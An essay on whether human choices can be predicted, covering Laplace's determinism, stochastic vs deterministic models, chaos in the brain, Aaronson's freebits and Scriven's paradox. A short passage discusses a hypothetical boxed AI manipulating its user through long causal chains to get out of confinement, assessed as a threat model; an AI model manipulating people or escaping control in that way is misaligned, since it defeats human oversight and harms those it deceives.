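# Predicting Human Choices: Deterministic and Stochastic Models of People, Manipulation and Planning

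## What it means to predict a choice

To predict a choice is to say, before a person acts, which option she will take or how probable each option is. People do this routinely without a theory. A shopkeeper orders stock because he expects customers to buy it, and a negotiator makes the offer she thinks the other side will accept. Economists and psychologists use explicit models, and lately machine learning. Philosophers have asked whether someone who knew enough about a person could always say in advance what that person would do, or whether even the best possible forecast would sometimes be only a probability. The answer matters most to those whose success depends on what other people choose, such as someone trying to manipulate a person, or someone whose plan fails if one of the people in it does something else.

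### Laplace's claim

The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known statement of the idea that enough knowledge would make everything predictable. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), he imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could carry out any calculation on these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon, though Laplace did not use the word "demon".

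Laplace meant this to cover people. He argued that every event has a cause, including a choice made by the freest will. If a person acted in one situation but not in another exactly like it, the choice would be an effect without a cause. He thought people believe in such choices only because they overlook their own less obvious motives.

Laplace's evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and he correctly predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Laplace inferred that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance. That is a large step, because the comet is good evidence only that some things follow laws exact enough to calculate with. For the human will, Laplace had just the general principle that everything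 has a cause, and he could cite nobody who had predicted a decision by calculation.

Laplace wrote that the human mind keeps moving towards the vast intelligence he had described but "will always remain infinitely removed" from it. The passage comes at the start of his book about probability, which he regarded as the tool for minds that lack such knowledge.

### Fixed, computable, and computable by someone

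Laplace's passage runs together three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately.

Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, defines determinism roughly as the claim that, given the way things are at some time, natural law fixes how things go afterward. This is a claim about the world, and whether it is true doesn't depend on anyone trying to predict anything.

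The claim that an ideal observer could work out the future goes well beyond determinism, because the observer must know the complete state of the world and all the laws, and must be able to do the calculation. If the observer is outside the universe, this is called external predictability. Embedded predictability is the stronger claim that a predictor inside the universe could do the same, even though its forecasts are themselves physical events. Every actual forecaster has been inside the universe. Hoefer reports that mathematical work of the last two centuries counts against embedded predictability, even for an infinite intelligence within the world it is trying to predict.

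A choice can be unpredictable even if the past fixed it completely, so failing to predict a choice does not show that nothing determined it. People toss coins because nobody can reliably predict how they will land, yet Hoefer cites a 2007 study by Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery in which a coin toss came out the same way whenever the starting conditions were the same. People watching a toss cannot predict the result because they do not know the coin's speed and spin. In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, so such ignorance can be very hard to overcome, and the system may look random while following exact laws.

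Predictability does not imply determinism either. Hoefer imagines a world that is regular and predictable except that, once in a thousand years, a particle appears from nowhere. Determinism is false there, yet almost every forecast would still come true. He concludes that, for finite forecasters inside the world, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all". Determinism helps only a forecaster who can get the relevant facts, and it does not guarantee that anyone can.

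Whether our world is deterministic is an open question. Many physicists think quantum mechanics has refuted determinism, but one version of quantum theory, Bohmian mechanics, is deterministic, and Hoefer considers the question unsettled. Much of what a manipulator or planner needs to know does not depend on the answer.

### The woman who picks A four times out of five

A deterministic model of choice predicts one choice for each complete description of the person and the situation. A stochastic model assigns a probability to each possible choice, even when the predictor has all the model's inputs. Both models are descriptions, so drawing conclusions about how the person works from either model's success requires further argument.

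Suppose that every morning a woman chooses between two drinks, A and B, and that over a long period she picks A on 80% of mornings. A predictor who always says "A" has an accuracy of 80%, meaning that 80% of the predictions are correct. A predictor who imitates her by saying "B" on a random 20% of mornings has an accuracy of only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Her choices could come about in two ways. In the first, she takes A whenever she has slept well and B whenever she has slept badly, which happens one night in five. A predictor who learns how she slept goes from 80% accuracy to 100%. In the second, each choice is random, with a probability of 0.8 for A regardless of how she slept or anything else, so no information can raise accuracy above 80%.

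If the bad nights come without any pattern, the record of her choices looks the same in both stories. About 11% of ten-morning stretches contain no B, and on the morning after a B, she chooses B again one time in five. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Bernoulli process. It is like repeated throws of a possibly loaded die, each independent of the rest. If the bad nights came in runs, the B's would too, and the record alone would help a predictor.

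An observer could ask the woman how she slept, but the hidden fact that determines her choice might be much harder to find out. Suppose she carries a number *x* between 0 and 1. If *x* is below 0.8, she picks A, and her number for the next morning is *x*/0.8. If *x* is 0.8 or more, she picks B, and her next number is (*x* − 0.8)/0.2. Starting at 0.5, she picks A, A, A, B, B, A. The rule involves no chance, yet for almost every starting number her choices look like independent draws with an 80% chance of A. An observer can learn nothing about the current value of *x* from her past choices, however many there are. Someone who could read *x* exactly would always predict correctly, but someone who sees only which drinks she picks can do no better than always predicting A.

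This rule is a lopsided version of the baker's system, one of the examples the philosopher Charlotte Werndl uses to make the point in general in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2009). She proves that for every stochastic process there is a deterministic system that gives the same predictions when observed. The equivalence depends on the observer seeing less than the whole state, so that several different states look alike and the same observation can be followed by different outcomes. She also shows that deterministic systems already used in science, not just contrived ones, produce Bernoulli processes. A predictor therefore cannot tell from a list of past choices alone whether the process behind them is deterministic or stochastic, and the tests that might settle the question need another kind of evidence.

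Forecasters often give a probability instead of a bare guess, and accuracy is then too crude a measure. Someone who says "95% A" every morning is right as often as someone who says "80% A", if one counts only the option they favour, but anyone who relies on the 95% figure will expect B only a quarter as often as it happens. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Someone who says "80% A" every morning is calibrated in both stories. In the sleep story, someone who asks about her night and then says "100% A" or "100% B" is also calibrated, and far more useful. Calibration therefore shows that a forecaster is honest about the limits of what he knows, but not that there was nothing more to find out.

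### Reducible and irreducible error

The predictor who always says "A" is wrong on 20% of mornings. All of that error is reducible in the sleep story, meaning more information or a better model would remove it, and irreducible in the chance story, where neither would reduce it.

Real cases are probably mixed. Suppose she sleeps badly one night in four. After a good night she always takes A, and after a bad one she takes B four times out of five. Overall she still picks A on 80% of mornings. A predictor who knows how she slept is now right 95% of the time, so 15 of the 20 percentage points of error were reducible. The other five may be chance, or they may come from a second hidden fact, such as a quarrel the evening before.

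Statisticians use "irreducible" more loosely than this, which can mislead. According to the textbook passage in *01 Overview of Regression Classification*, irreducible error may come from variables that nobody measured as well as from variation that nobody could measure. Its example is a patient whose risk of a bad reaction to a drug changes with how well he feels that day. In this looser sense, the woman's sleep is a source of irreducible error until somebody asks her about it.

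The looser usage helps in judging a theory's accuracy, which is hard to interpret on its own. An accuracy of 55% is very good for predicting from past returns whether a share will rise, but very poor for predicting the Earth's movement from the masses and positions of the sun and planets. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) define irreducible error as the average error of the best possible rule given a fixed set of measured features. They estimate it by grouping cases with identical features and finding the best single guess for each group, which works when each group has many cases. A theory's completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that it delivers. In the mixed case above, with sleep as the only measured feature, the naive error is 20% and the best achievable error is 5%, so a theory with an error of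 10% would be (20 − 10)/(20 − 5), or about 67%, complete.

But the floor is 5% only if the forecaster knows about sleep and nothing else. If he also knows about the quarrels, it may drop to zero. For this reason, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that nobody should call an outcome unpredictable without saying what information the forecaster has. They write the true outcome as *f*\*(*x*) + ε, where *x* is a perfectly chosen and perfectly measured set of facts, *f*\* is the true rule connecting those facts to the outcome, and ε is randomness that no research could remove. Actual forecasts fall short of this ideal because of errors that can all be reduced. The forecaster may have the wrong rule, or he may have trained it on faulty records of the outcome, as when a waiter writes down the wrong drink. He may also have poor or missing facts about the person,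 as when she says she slept well and did not.

Yan and Rahal conclude that it is impossible to know whether one has removed all the reducible error. I think success is stronger evidence here than failure. If a predictor who knows about the woman's sleep is right on a thousand new mornings in a row, very little room is left for chance. But predictors who stay at 80% after trying a thousand different facts might still be missing one that matters. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) faced this difficulty with real data in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. Their best models explained less than half of the variation in how widely posts spread on Twitter, despite an unprecedented volume of information about users, content and past performance. They judged that this was close to the realistic limit, but they needed a separate model of where the errors came from to reach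 that conclusion.

### How much is "sufficiently informed"?

Laplace gave an example of how a probability depends on what a person knows. One of three urns holds only black balls and the other two only white, and someone is about to draw from urn C. If you know nothing more, the probability of drawing black is one third. It rises to one half if you learn that urn A holds white balls, and to certainty if you learn that B does too, though nothing in urn C has changed. Laplace thought all probabilities were like this, relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. He denied that the chance story about the drinks could happen.

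The claim that a "sufficiently informed" predictor could foresee a choice means little unless we specify what the predictor knows. It might know the person's past choices, her psychology (what she wants, what she believes and what mood she is in), the state of her brain, or the position and motion of every particle in her body and surroundings. With an ideal rule, more facts can never make the forecast worse, because the rule could ignore them. But a real predictor with few cases to learn from can do worse with more facts, because it can mistake coincidences in the data for regularities.

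A person's choices can be deterministic at one level of description and stochastic at another. Even if every particle in a woman's body obeys deterministic laws, a psychologist may only be able to assign probabilities to her choices, because many different brain states go with the same mood and beliefs. The reverse is also possible. Physicists who believe in quantum chance generally accept that it averages out in large objects, and a lifelong vegetarian's refusal of a steak may be as safe a prediction as any in social life, even if her electrons behave randomly.

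A complete description of a person would not be enough to predict their choices, because those choices also depend on events outside the person. In Hoefer's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ted will go to the fridge for a beer when the football starts on a normal Saturday, unless his phone is about to ring with tragic news. The call is not part of Ted's psychology or brain. Forecasts made well in advance require information about a larger region. If a bright star catches Mary's eye tonight and she stays outside to look at it, the light that kept her there was beyond the solar system a month ago. To determine what she does tonight from the state of the world a month earlier, one would need to know the state of everything within a light-month of her.

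How well we can predict a choice depends as much on what we are trying to predict as on what we know. Yan and Rahal point out that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than her vote three elections from now, and that predicting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting when. Similarly, it may be nearly certain that the woman with the drinks will order, even if the minute she does so is a matter of chance.

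## Physical limits on knowing what a brain will do

Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the exact position of everything. A predictor inside the universe would have to measure those positions, and its measurements would contain errors. Small errors often matter little. For example, an astronomer who gets a comet's position slightly wrong gets the date of its return slightly wrong. In a chaotic system, though, a small error grows until the forecast is useless. Some researchers argue that the brain is chaotic, and that nobody, however intelligent, could foresee everything a person will choose.

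### The argument from chaos

A detailed version of this argument comes from an investigation for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, asked what a "superintelligence" could not do. They meant something with unlimited intellect, memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their argument has four steps:

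1. In some systems, small errors grow exponentially.
2. No measurement is perfectly precise.
3. The brain is such a system, in the respects that matter for choice.
4. So there are some choices that no intelligence can foresee.

Heninger and Johnson's argument does not require chance, and they take no position on whether determinism is true. They grant Laplace that exact knowledge of the present might give exact knowledge of the future, but reply that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future only for a short time. The argument therefore concerns embedded predictability. It would not apply to an observer outside the universe who knew its exact state without measuring it.

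Imprecise instruments are only one source of error. A theory may be slightly wrong outside the conditions in which people have tested it, computers round their numbers, and outside influences disturb the system under study. Heat and quantum effects add uncertainty at very small scales. A better forecaster could reduce some of these errors but not all of them.

The weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better computers may extend that range, but perhaps not by much. Selz and Craig write in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that simulations indicate tiny disturbances spread to the largest scales of the atmosphere in about two weeks, which would limit how far ahead anyone could forecast.

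### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A short formula gives the horizon, meaning how long a forecast of a chaotic system stays good enough to use:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here *T* is the horizon, δ is the error in the initial measurement, and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which errors grow, so an error of δ becomes δe^(λ*t*) after time *t*. Setting this equal to Δ and solving for *t* gives the formula, which appears in this form in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016). In the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, an error grows by a factor of about 2.72.

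*Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* points out that the forecast horizon depends mainly on λ and only weakly on the precision of the measurement, because it grows with the logarithm of that precision. According to *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025), meaningful forecasts conventionally extend no more than two or three Lyapunov times ahead. This rule of thumb fits a forecaster whose initial error is between about 5% and 14% of the error she can tolerate. Someone with much better instruments can see further, but the precision required grows exponentially with the horizon.

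AI Impacts uses a simplified game of pinball to illustrate how quickly small errors grow. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the others. If the player's estimate of where the ball will strike a disk is off by a small distance *d*, the ball meets the curved surface at an angle that differs from the expected one by at least *d*/*R*, and the bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, it is off course by at least 2*Ld*/*R*, or five times *d*. Every further bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

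An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. In the formula, λ is ln 5 per bounce, and a thousandfold better measurement buys ln 1000/ln 5, or about 4.3 extra bounces:

| Error at launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
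|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

AI Impacts claims that no intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This looks wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball. The principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be fixed, which restricts an object's motion less the heavier it is. For an 80-gram ball, a rough calculation puts the quantum limit nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. Heat and surface roughness would probably make the forecast fail sooner. But the mistake hardly weakens the argument, because even a limit ten million times finer adds only ten bounces.

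The pinball example makes the formula look more reliable than it is. Boffetta and colleagues, in *Predictability*, call it "too naive" for any realistic system. The Lyapunov exponent is an average, and errors may grow much faster at some moments than at others. It also describes the growth of errors that are almost zero, whereas real errors may grow differently once they are large. If the formula applies to brains at all, the prediction horizon probably varies from moment to moment.

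### Chaos and noise in nerve cells

Whether the brain amplifies errors in this way is much less certain than the mathematics. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), also by Heninger and Johnson, collects the evidence, mostly following a 2003 review by Korn and Faure. Many of the experiments are decades old and used animals. They show both chaotic and orderly activity at every scale, sometimes with rapid switches between the two.

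Single neurons can be chaotic. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote equations for the electrical activity of the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick. Depending on the conditions, the equations produce steady, periodic or chaotic activity. Experiments on the axon show similar behaviour, although some of the electrical and chemical stimulation was very unlike anything in a living squid. Researchers also found signs of chaos in neurons from a sea slug, but the recording was short and the pattern of activity changed during it. One neuron in the spiny lobster operates close to the point where regular firing gives way to chaos.

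Connecting neurons can create chaos or remove it. Makarenko and Llinás found clear chaos among connected neurons from the guinea pig's inferior olive, in the brainstem. Uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In other experiments, chaotic neurons became regular once they joined a network.

In two experiments on the senses, whether neural activity was chaotic depended on what the animal or person was perceiving. Crevier and Meister recorded the retinas of salamanders and people during a flashing light. At fewer than 9 flashes a second, the retina responded to each flash in the same way. Above 9, its response repeated only every two flashes, above 12 only every four, and above 15 it became chaotic. In rabbits, the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, is normally chaotic, but its activity becomes periodic when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise,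 with a different rhythm for each smell. The rabbit result poses a problem for the argument from chaos because it suggests that a chaotic part of the brain can settle into a repeatable state when the animal perceives something meaningful, and people often choose in response to meaningful things.

The main evidence for the brain as a whole comes from the electroencephalogram, or EEG, in which each electrode records the combined electrical activity of millions of neurons. Researchers disagree about whether a normal EEG is chaotic. Some have found signs of chaos, but others have shown that certain kinds of random noise produce similar patterns. If there is chaos, it involves too many variables to reconstruct easily from a recording. This is Werndl's problem in practice, since the same recording may fit either chaos or chance. Either would make prediction harder, so the difference may not matter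 much to a predictor. The evidence is clearer during epileptic seizures, when the EEG shows a simpler kind of chaos and uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

These figures imply that forecasts of brain activity would fail very quickly. Suppose a scanner measured the state of the brain with an error a billionth of the size that would ruin a forecast. The error would have to double about thirty times to reach that size, which would take 9 to 15 seconds at the rate seen in seizures and at most 0.3 seconds at the rate in the guinea pig's cells.

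But these horizons apply to electrical activity, not choices. Someone could predict whether a man will take the train to work without knowing which of his neurons will fire at 8:03. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict a human brain, which is easy to accept, because a complete prediction would cover every neuron. Showing that choices are unpredictable too would require the much stronger claim that chaos changes what people choose. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, but they describe its effect on behaviour as at least partly an unsolved question.

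### Whether microscopic noise reaches behaviour

An atom's motion can change a choice only if each level of the brain passes the disturbance up to the next, from molecules to neurons to networks to behavior. If one level in the middle averaged the disturbances out, a predictor could ignore everything below it.

The electrons in a computer chip move randomly, but engineers design each bit to stay at 0 or 1 regardless, so the same program with the same input gives the same result. A brain could get some of the same protection by averaging over many neurons. If 10,000 neurons each carry a signal with an independent error of 10%, the error in their average is about 0.1%. Averaging helps less if the neurons share their errors, because shared errors do not cancel.

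AI Impacts doubts that the brain has a protective level of this kind, because neurons have complicated internal activity and are not simple switches. Heninger and Johnson argue that this could affect how detailed a simulation of a person's brain must be to predict what the person will do. If neurons are themselves chaotic, representing each one with a few variables may not be enough, and the programmer may have to simulate their proteins. If the proteins amplify still smaller disturbances, the programmer may have to simulate atoms.

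Some quantum effects in biology reach larger scales. They help plants capture light efficiently and seem to let some birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. AI Impacts knows of no evidence that anything similar happens in the human brain. In the human eye, a single rod cell responds to a single photon, but the retina does not seem to send the brain a signal until it has detected nearly ten photons, so a middle level appears to filter out microscopic events.

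Ordinary heat could also make a brain unpredictable, without any special quantum effect, because molecules in a warm cell are always moving. Tracking every molecule in a living brain would take an enormous amount of energy, and the measurements might damage the brain. AI Impacts goes further and argues that not even a superintelligence could track this motion, because it could then sort fast atoms from slow ones and create a temperature difference without doing any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Physicists usually resolve that puzzle by pointing out that storing and erasing the information takes energy, so the second law does not rule out such tracking.

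In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) try to trace noise from molecules to a human action. They start with colliding balls of radius *r* that travel an average distance *l* between collisions. Quantum mechanics makes it slightly uncertain how far off-centre two balls will collide. If that initial uncertainty is Δ*b*, it grows to Δ*b*(1 + 2*l*/*r*)ⁿ after *n* collisions. Once it is as large as *r*, quantum uncertainty affects which ball takes part in the next collision. This takes ln(*r*/Δ*b*)/ln(1 + 2*l*/*r*) collisions, an expression with the same form as the horizon formula. Albrecht and Phillips argue that the randomness of molecules around us is entirely quantum in origin, and they trace the randomness of a coin toss to the jostling of polypeptides (chains of amino acids) in the human nervous system.

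This fits the finding that a coin lands the same way whenever it starts the same way, since the variation in ordinary tosses must then come from the person tossing. If Albrecht and Phillips are right, molecular noise affects behaviour, at least through tiny differences in how a hand moves. But a coin toss is unusually sensitive to such differences, which is why people use it. The person's decision to toss the coin might be the same however much noise there was. If microscopic noise does change choices, it probably does so mostly when the person finds the options nearly equal.

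Even if the motion of individual molecules had no effect on a brain's larger-scale activity, that activity could be hard to predict. If it were chaotic, it would amplify small differences in what the person saw and heard, and a predictor would have to know her surroundings precisely enough to capture those differences.

### Aaronson's unclonable facts

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a different physical limit in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). It is based on the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which states that no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's choices depend on unknown quantum states inside her, a predictor who tried to duplicate her brain to see what it would do could not copy those states perfectly, and measuring them would generally change them.

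Someone who knows a system's quantum state can calculate the probability of each measurement result, even though she cannot say which result will occur. But Aaronson suggested that nobody has a sound basis for assigning probabilities to some states, which he called freebits. These would date from the beginning of the universe and would have remained undisturbed since, and light left over from the Big Bang might carry them. When such a state affected a brain, chaos could amplify it into a difference in what the person does.

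Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. If Aaronson's suggestion is correct, some choices are uncertain in this sense, and both deterministic and stochastic models would fail to predict them. No predictor could be guaranteed to make calibrated forecasts of those choices. Aaronson was partly interested in free will, but he also thought it worth knowing whether a machine could predict people, whatever the answer implies about freedom.

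Aaronson rejected the objection that a predictor could treat both values of a freebit as equally likely, work out what the person would do in each case, and report the resulting probabilities. He replied that nothing justifies equal probabilities over slightly unequal ones, and that with thousands of freebits, a slight error about each can become a huge error about all of them. Suppose a choice between two options depends on which value the majority of 10,000 freebits take. A predictor who gives each value a 50% chance will also give each option a 50% chance. If one value actually has a 51% chance for each freebit, the option it favors has about a 98% chance.

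Critics also ask what freebits add, since the molecules in every cell already move unpredictably. Aaronson agreed that if freebits or molecules merely supply random numbers to a brain that is otherwise like a computer, a predictor can still give calibrated probabilities. His proposal requires a brain that nobody can cleanly divide into a part that computes and a part that supplies noise. He knew of no strong argument from physics or biology that real brains are not like this, but he did not claim to know that they are.

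The proposal is therefore possible but poorly supported. For it to be true, ancient quantum states would have to reach the brain undisturbed, the brain would have to amplify them, and they would have to affect choices in a way that ordinary randomness could not imitate. Aaronson presented this as speculation that neuroscience could one day refute. If a person's choices kept to stable frequencies over many years, that would be some evidence that freebits rarely affect those choices, since the proposal gives no reason to expect such stability.

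### What the argument leaves predictable

People can foresee some behaviour long in advance, so AI Impacts calls it "clearly false" that chaos makes everything people do unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson do not make that claim. A man who speaks only Polish will almost certainly still be speaking Polish to his wife in ten years. A surgeon who has to operate on Monday will probably be at the hospital, and if her car breaks down she will take a taxi. In cases like these, people correct small disturbances instead of amplifying them. The horizon formula therefore does not limit forecasts of the surgeon's arrival, even though her route may be unpredictable.

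Readers made a similar point in the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the discussion site LessWrong. One argued that human brains reliably do things that would be wildly improbable by chance, such as getting people to the Moon, so there must be regularities that explain how. The commenter agreed that chaos matters for forecasting one person's exact thoughts and behaviour hours or days ahead, but thought it would be crazy to expect such forecasts anyway.

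Some people seem to expect an AI to make plans that work through long chains of small effects. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow. The argument from chaos is strong against such a plan if the AI cannot intervene again, because the plan depends on small details in a long series of people and situations. The argument is much weaker against a plan that depends only on a surgeon going to work.

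Another reply is that the argument applies equally to human planners, who manage anyway. Nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead, and people build roofs. AI Impacts concluded from the pinball calculation that nobody can plan a strategy for consistently doing well at something she cannot predict. Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that good pinball players do consistently well. One quoted the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. AI Impacts had itself explained how they do it: they catch the ball with the flippers and send it along routes where its motion is predictable. The 12-bounce limit is a limit on forecasting a ball that nobody touches, and it does not show how well anyone can play. (Whether someone could steer a person whose choices she cannot predict is a separate question.)

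This reply seems right to me about planning, but it does not refute the point about prediction. Most of the critics accept that errors grow as calculated. They deny that this severely limits what an intelligent planner can achieve, because she can often choose a plan that does not depend on the unpredictable part.

Each new measurement also restarts the prediction horizon. A scan of someone's brain from last week probably no longer matches its current state in fine detail, but a forecaster who watches her until the moment she chooses needs to predict only a few seconds ahead. Weather forecasters likewise make Saturday's forecast more accurate by updating it on Friday. So chaos does the most damage to predictions that forecasters must make long in advance and cannot revise.

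Finally, a system's statistics can be predictable even when its details are not. Nobody can predict the temperature in Paris at noon on a particular day two years from now, but July will probably be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are predictable. If a person's brain is like this, chaos may make it impossible to predict which drink she will take on a given morning without making the forecast "80% A" any less reliable. One LessWrong commenter argued that a random number generator would work just as well for anything a brain uses chaos for. If so, a stochastic model could capture everything about her choices that chaos allows anyone to know.

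Even the probabilities of a person's choices may not always be predictable. In some chaotic systems, the statistics change unpredictably or depend on small differences in how the system started. AI Impacts reports that chaos in the human brain and other human systems is often of this kind. In a person, it might show up as a habit that changes for no reason anyone could have detected beforehand. A forecaster who had been well calibrated for years would then get the probabilities wrong, and would find out only after the person had started to behave differently.

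## Predictions that the person can learn about

Even if a predictor could measure a brain perfectly, so that chaos caused no errors, people could still find out what they were predicted to do and then do something else. A voter who reads an election forecast may change her vote because of it, whereas publishing the date of Halley's comet's return had no effect on when it came back.

People can infer a prediction about themselves, and respond to it, without being told. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gave the example of an insurance agent who reads a driver's record and refuses him collision cover. The driver can tell from the refusal that the agent expects another accident. If he then drives more carefully, the agent may turn out to be wrong.

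### Scriven's proof

Scriven called a person contrapredictive if proving the predictor wrong matters more to her than the gap between her best and worst options. Suppose the woman who chooses between two drinks every morning values A at 5 and B at 3, and surprising the predictor adds 3. If he expects A, A is worth 5 to her and B is worth 6. If he expects B, B is worth 3 and A is worth 8. Either way, she does better by taking the drink he doesn't expect. Scriven thought such motives were common in cards, business, love and war.

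A contrapredictive person can make herself harder to predict by choosing at random. If she has *n* options and a good source of randomness, the predictor has one chance in *n* of being right. People are not always good at randomising in their heads. Choosing at random also makes her only as unpredictable as a roulette wheel, and Scriven wanted a stronger result.

His proof gives her another strategy, which is to work out the prediction for herself and then violate it. She has at least two options and could take any of them. She knows all the information the predictor is using, and she has time to calculate what follows from it before she must choose. The proof runs as follows:

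1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will take A, and suppose this is true.
2. She has the same information, so she can work out that it implies A.
3. She therefore knows that the predictor expects A.
4. She wants to prove him wrong, so she takes B.
5. It is then false that she will take A, which contradicts the first step.

Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or none. Psychologists already knew that announcing a prediction could spoil it, and they could reply that the predictor should keep it secret. Scriven wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Secrecy does not help here, because the woman did not need to be told the prediction.

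If the predictor foresees her defiance and switches his prediction to B, she can still take A, provided she knows the method he used and can follow it to B herself. He could predict only that she will not do what he says, but this is little use when she has ten drinks to choose from, because it rules out just one.

Perhaps an onlooker could predict them both. Scriven agreed, so long as the woman did not know what the onlooker knew, or did not mind him being right. If she wants to defeat him as well, she may need a third drink, because if there are only two and the predictors name different ones, one of them must be right. In general, she can defeat one fewer predictor than she has options.

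Scriven also considered a gadget that predicts the woman's choices by a process nobody understands. It could be right every time during a trial period, and that record would then be a reason to trust its readings. If the woman knows the record and can get the readings, she can do the opposite of what they predict, and the gadget will start to fail.

The proof assumes that she can do otherwise, which looks like its weakest part. Someone might object that if the predictor knew everything about her, she would have to do what he predicted. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. A predictor guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns it the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have had to say "left" or "right", so each guess has an even chance of matching what that predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that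 none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. If Scriven defied all ten, he has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that perfect knowledge would have produced. A simple machine could pass the same test, so it shows only an ability to do the opposite of what is predicted.

According to the proof, the predictor can win only if he knows something that the person he is predicting does not know he knows. Scriven advised anyone with such an advantage to save it for when a lot is at stake, because acting on it may reveal it. The person trying to avoid prediction can also make it harder by adding to her options. In Scriven's example, a defender can protect one of two cities and has a 75% chance of stopping an attack on the city he protects, so his overall chance of success is 37.5%. If the attacker is willing to consider three more cities, that chance falls to 15%.

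### Whether both can finish the calculation

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied that Scriven's proof depends on an assumption he had not noticed, that the predictor and the woman can both finish their calculations. The predictor's failure is interesting only if he has done as well as anyone could, so he must be able to finish his, and the woman must be able to finish hers to find out what to avoid. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it.

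To predict what the woman will do, the predictor must work out what she will calculate, but she is calculating what he will predict. Suppose that each needs at least one more step than the other takes. If she takes 100 steps, he needs 101, but then she needs 102, and so on, so they cannot both finish.

If the predictor finishes the calculation and the person he is predicting does not, she has no prediction to defy and he is right. If he does not finish, he has to guess. Either outcome shows only that one of them had more computing power, not that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

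Lewis and Richardson thought ordinary language hides the problem. For any given woman, some possible predictor has enough computing power to predict her, and for any given predictor, some possible woman has enough to avoid being predicted by him. We can summarize this by saying that both can do enough, but this does not imply that both can do enough against each other. Lewis and Richardson accepted that every predictor could meet someone he cannot predict, but Scriven needed a person whom no predictor could predict.

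He could have got one by supposing that the woman can calculate for as long as she likes and put off her choice until she finishes. Lewis and Richardson answered that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, both would calculate forever, which nobody can do even in principle.

Their reply succeeds against Scriven's strongest claim, and it matters in practice. A poker player can often work out what his opponent expects, because both have watched the same betting and know the same theory. But an ordinary person has little hope of working out a secret forecast made by a predictor with far more data and computing power than she has, so being contrary is unlikely to protect her from being predicted.

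### A prediction she is shown

The race disappears if the predictor has to show the woman his answer. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, built their version of the argument on this. A predictor must write down 0 or 1 at a fixed time, and a voter will later choose 0 or 1 in a referendum. Call the prediction *P* and the act *A*. The predictor succeeds if *P* = *A*. But the voter finds out what he wrote, and she always does the opposite, so *A* = not-*P*. To succeed, he would have to write down a *P* for which

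*P* = not-*P*

and no such number exists. He may have unlimited information and computing power, and she needs hardly any. A device with two lights and a switch could take her place.

The outcome is still determined. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever he cannot find a solution. Then he will write 0 and she will choose 1, and anyone who knows the arrangement, including him, can foresee this. He cannot write the right answer on the paper, because if he wrote 1 she would choose 0. The paradox therefore limits only what he can truthfully tell her, and he may still know what she will do.

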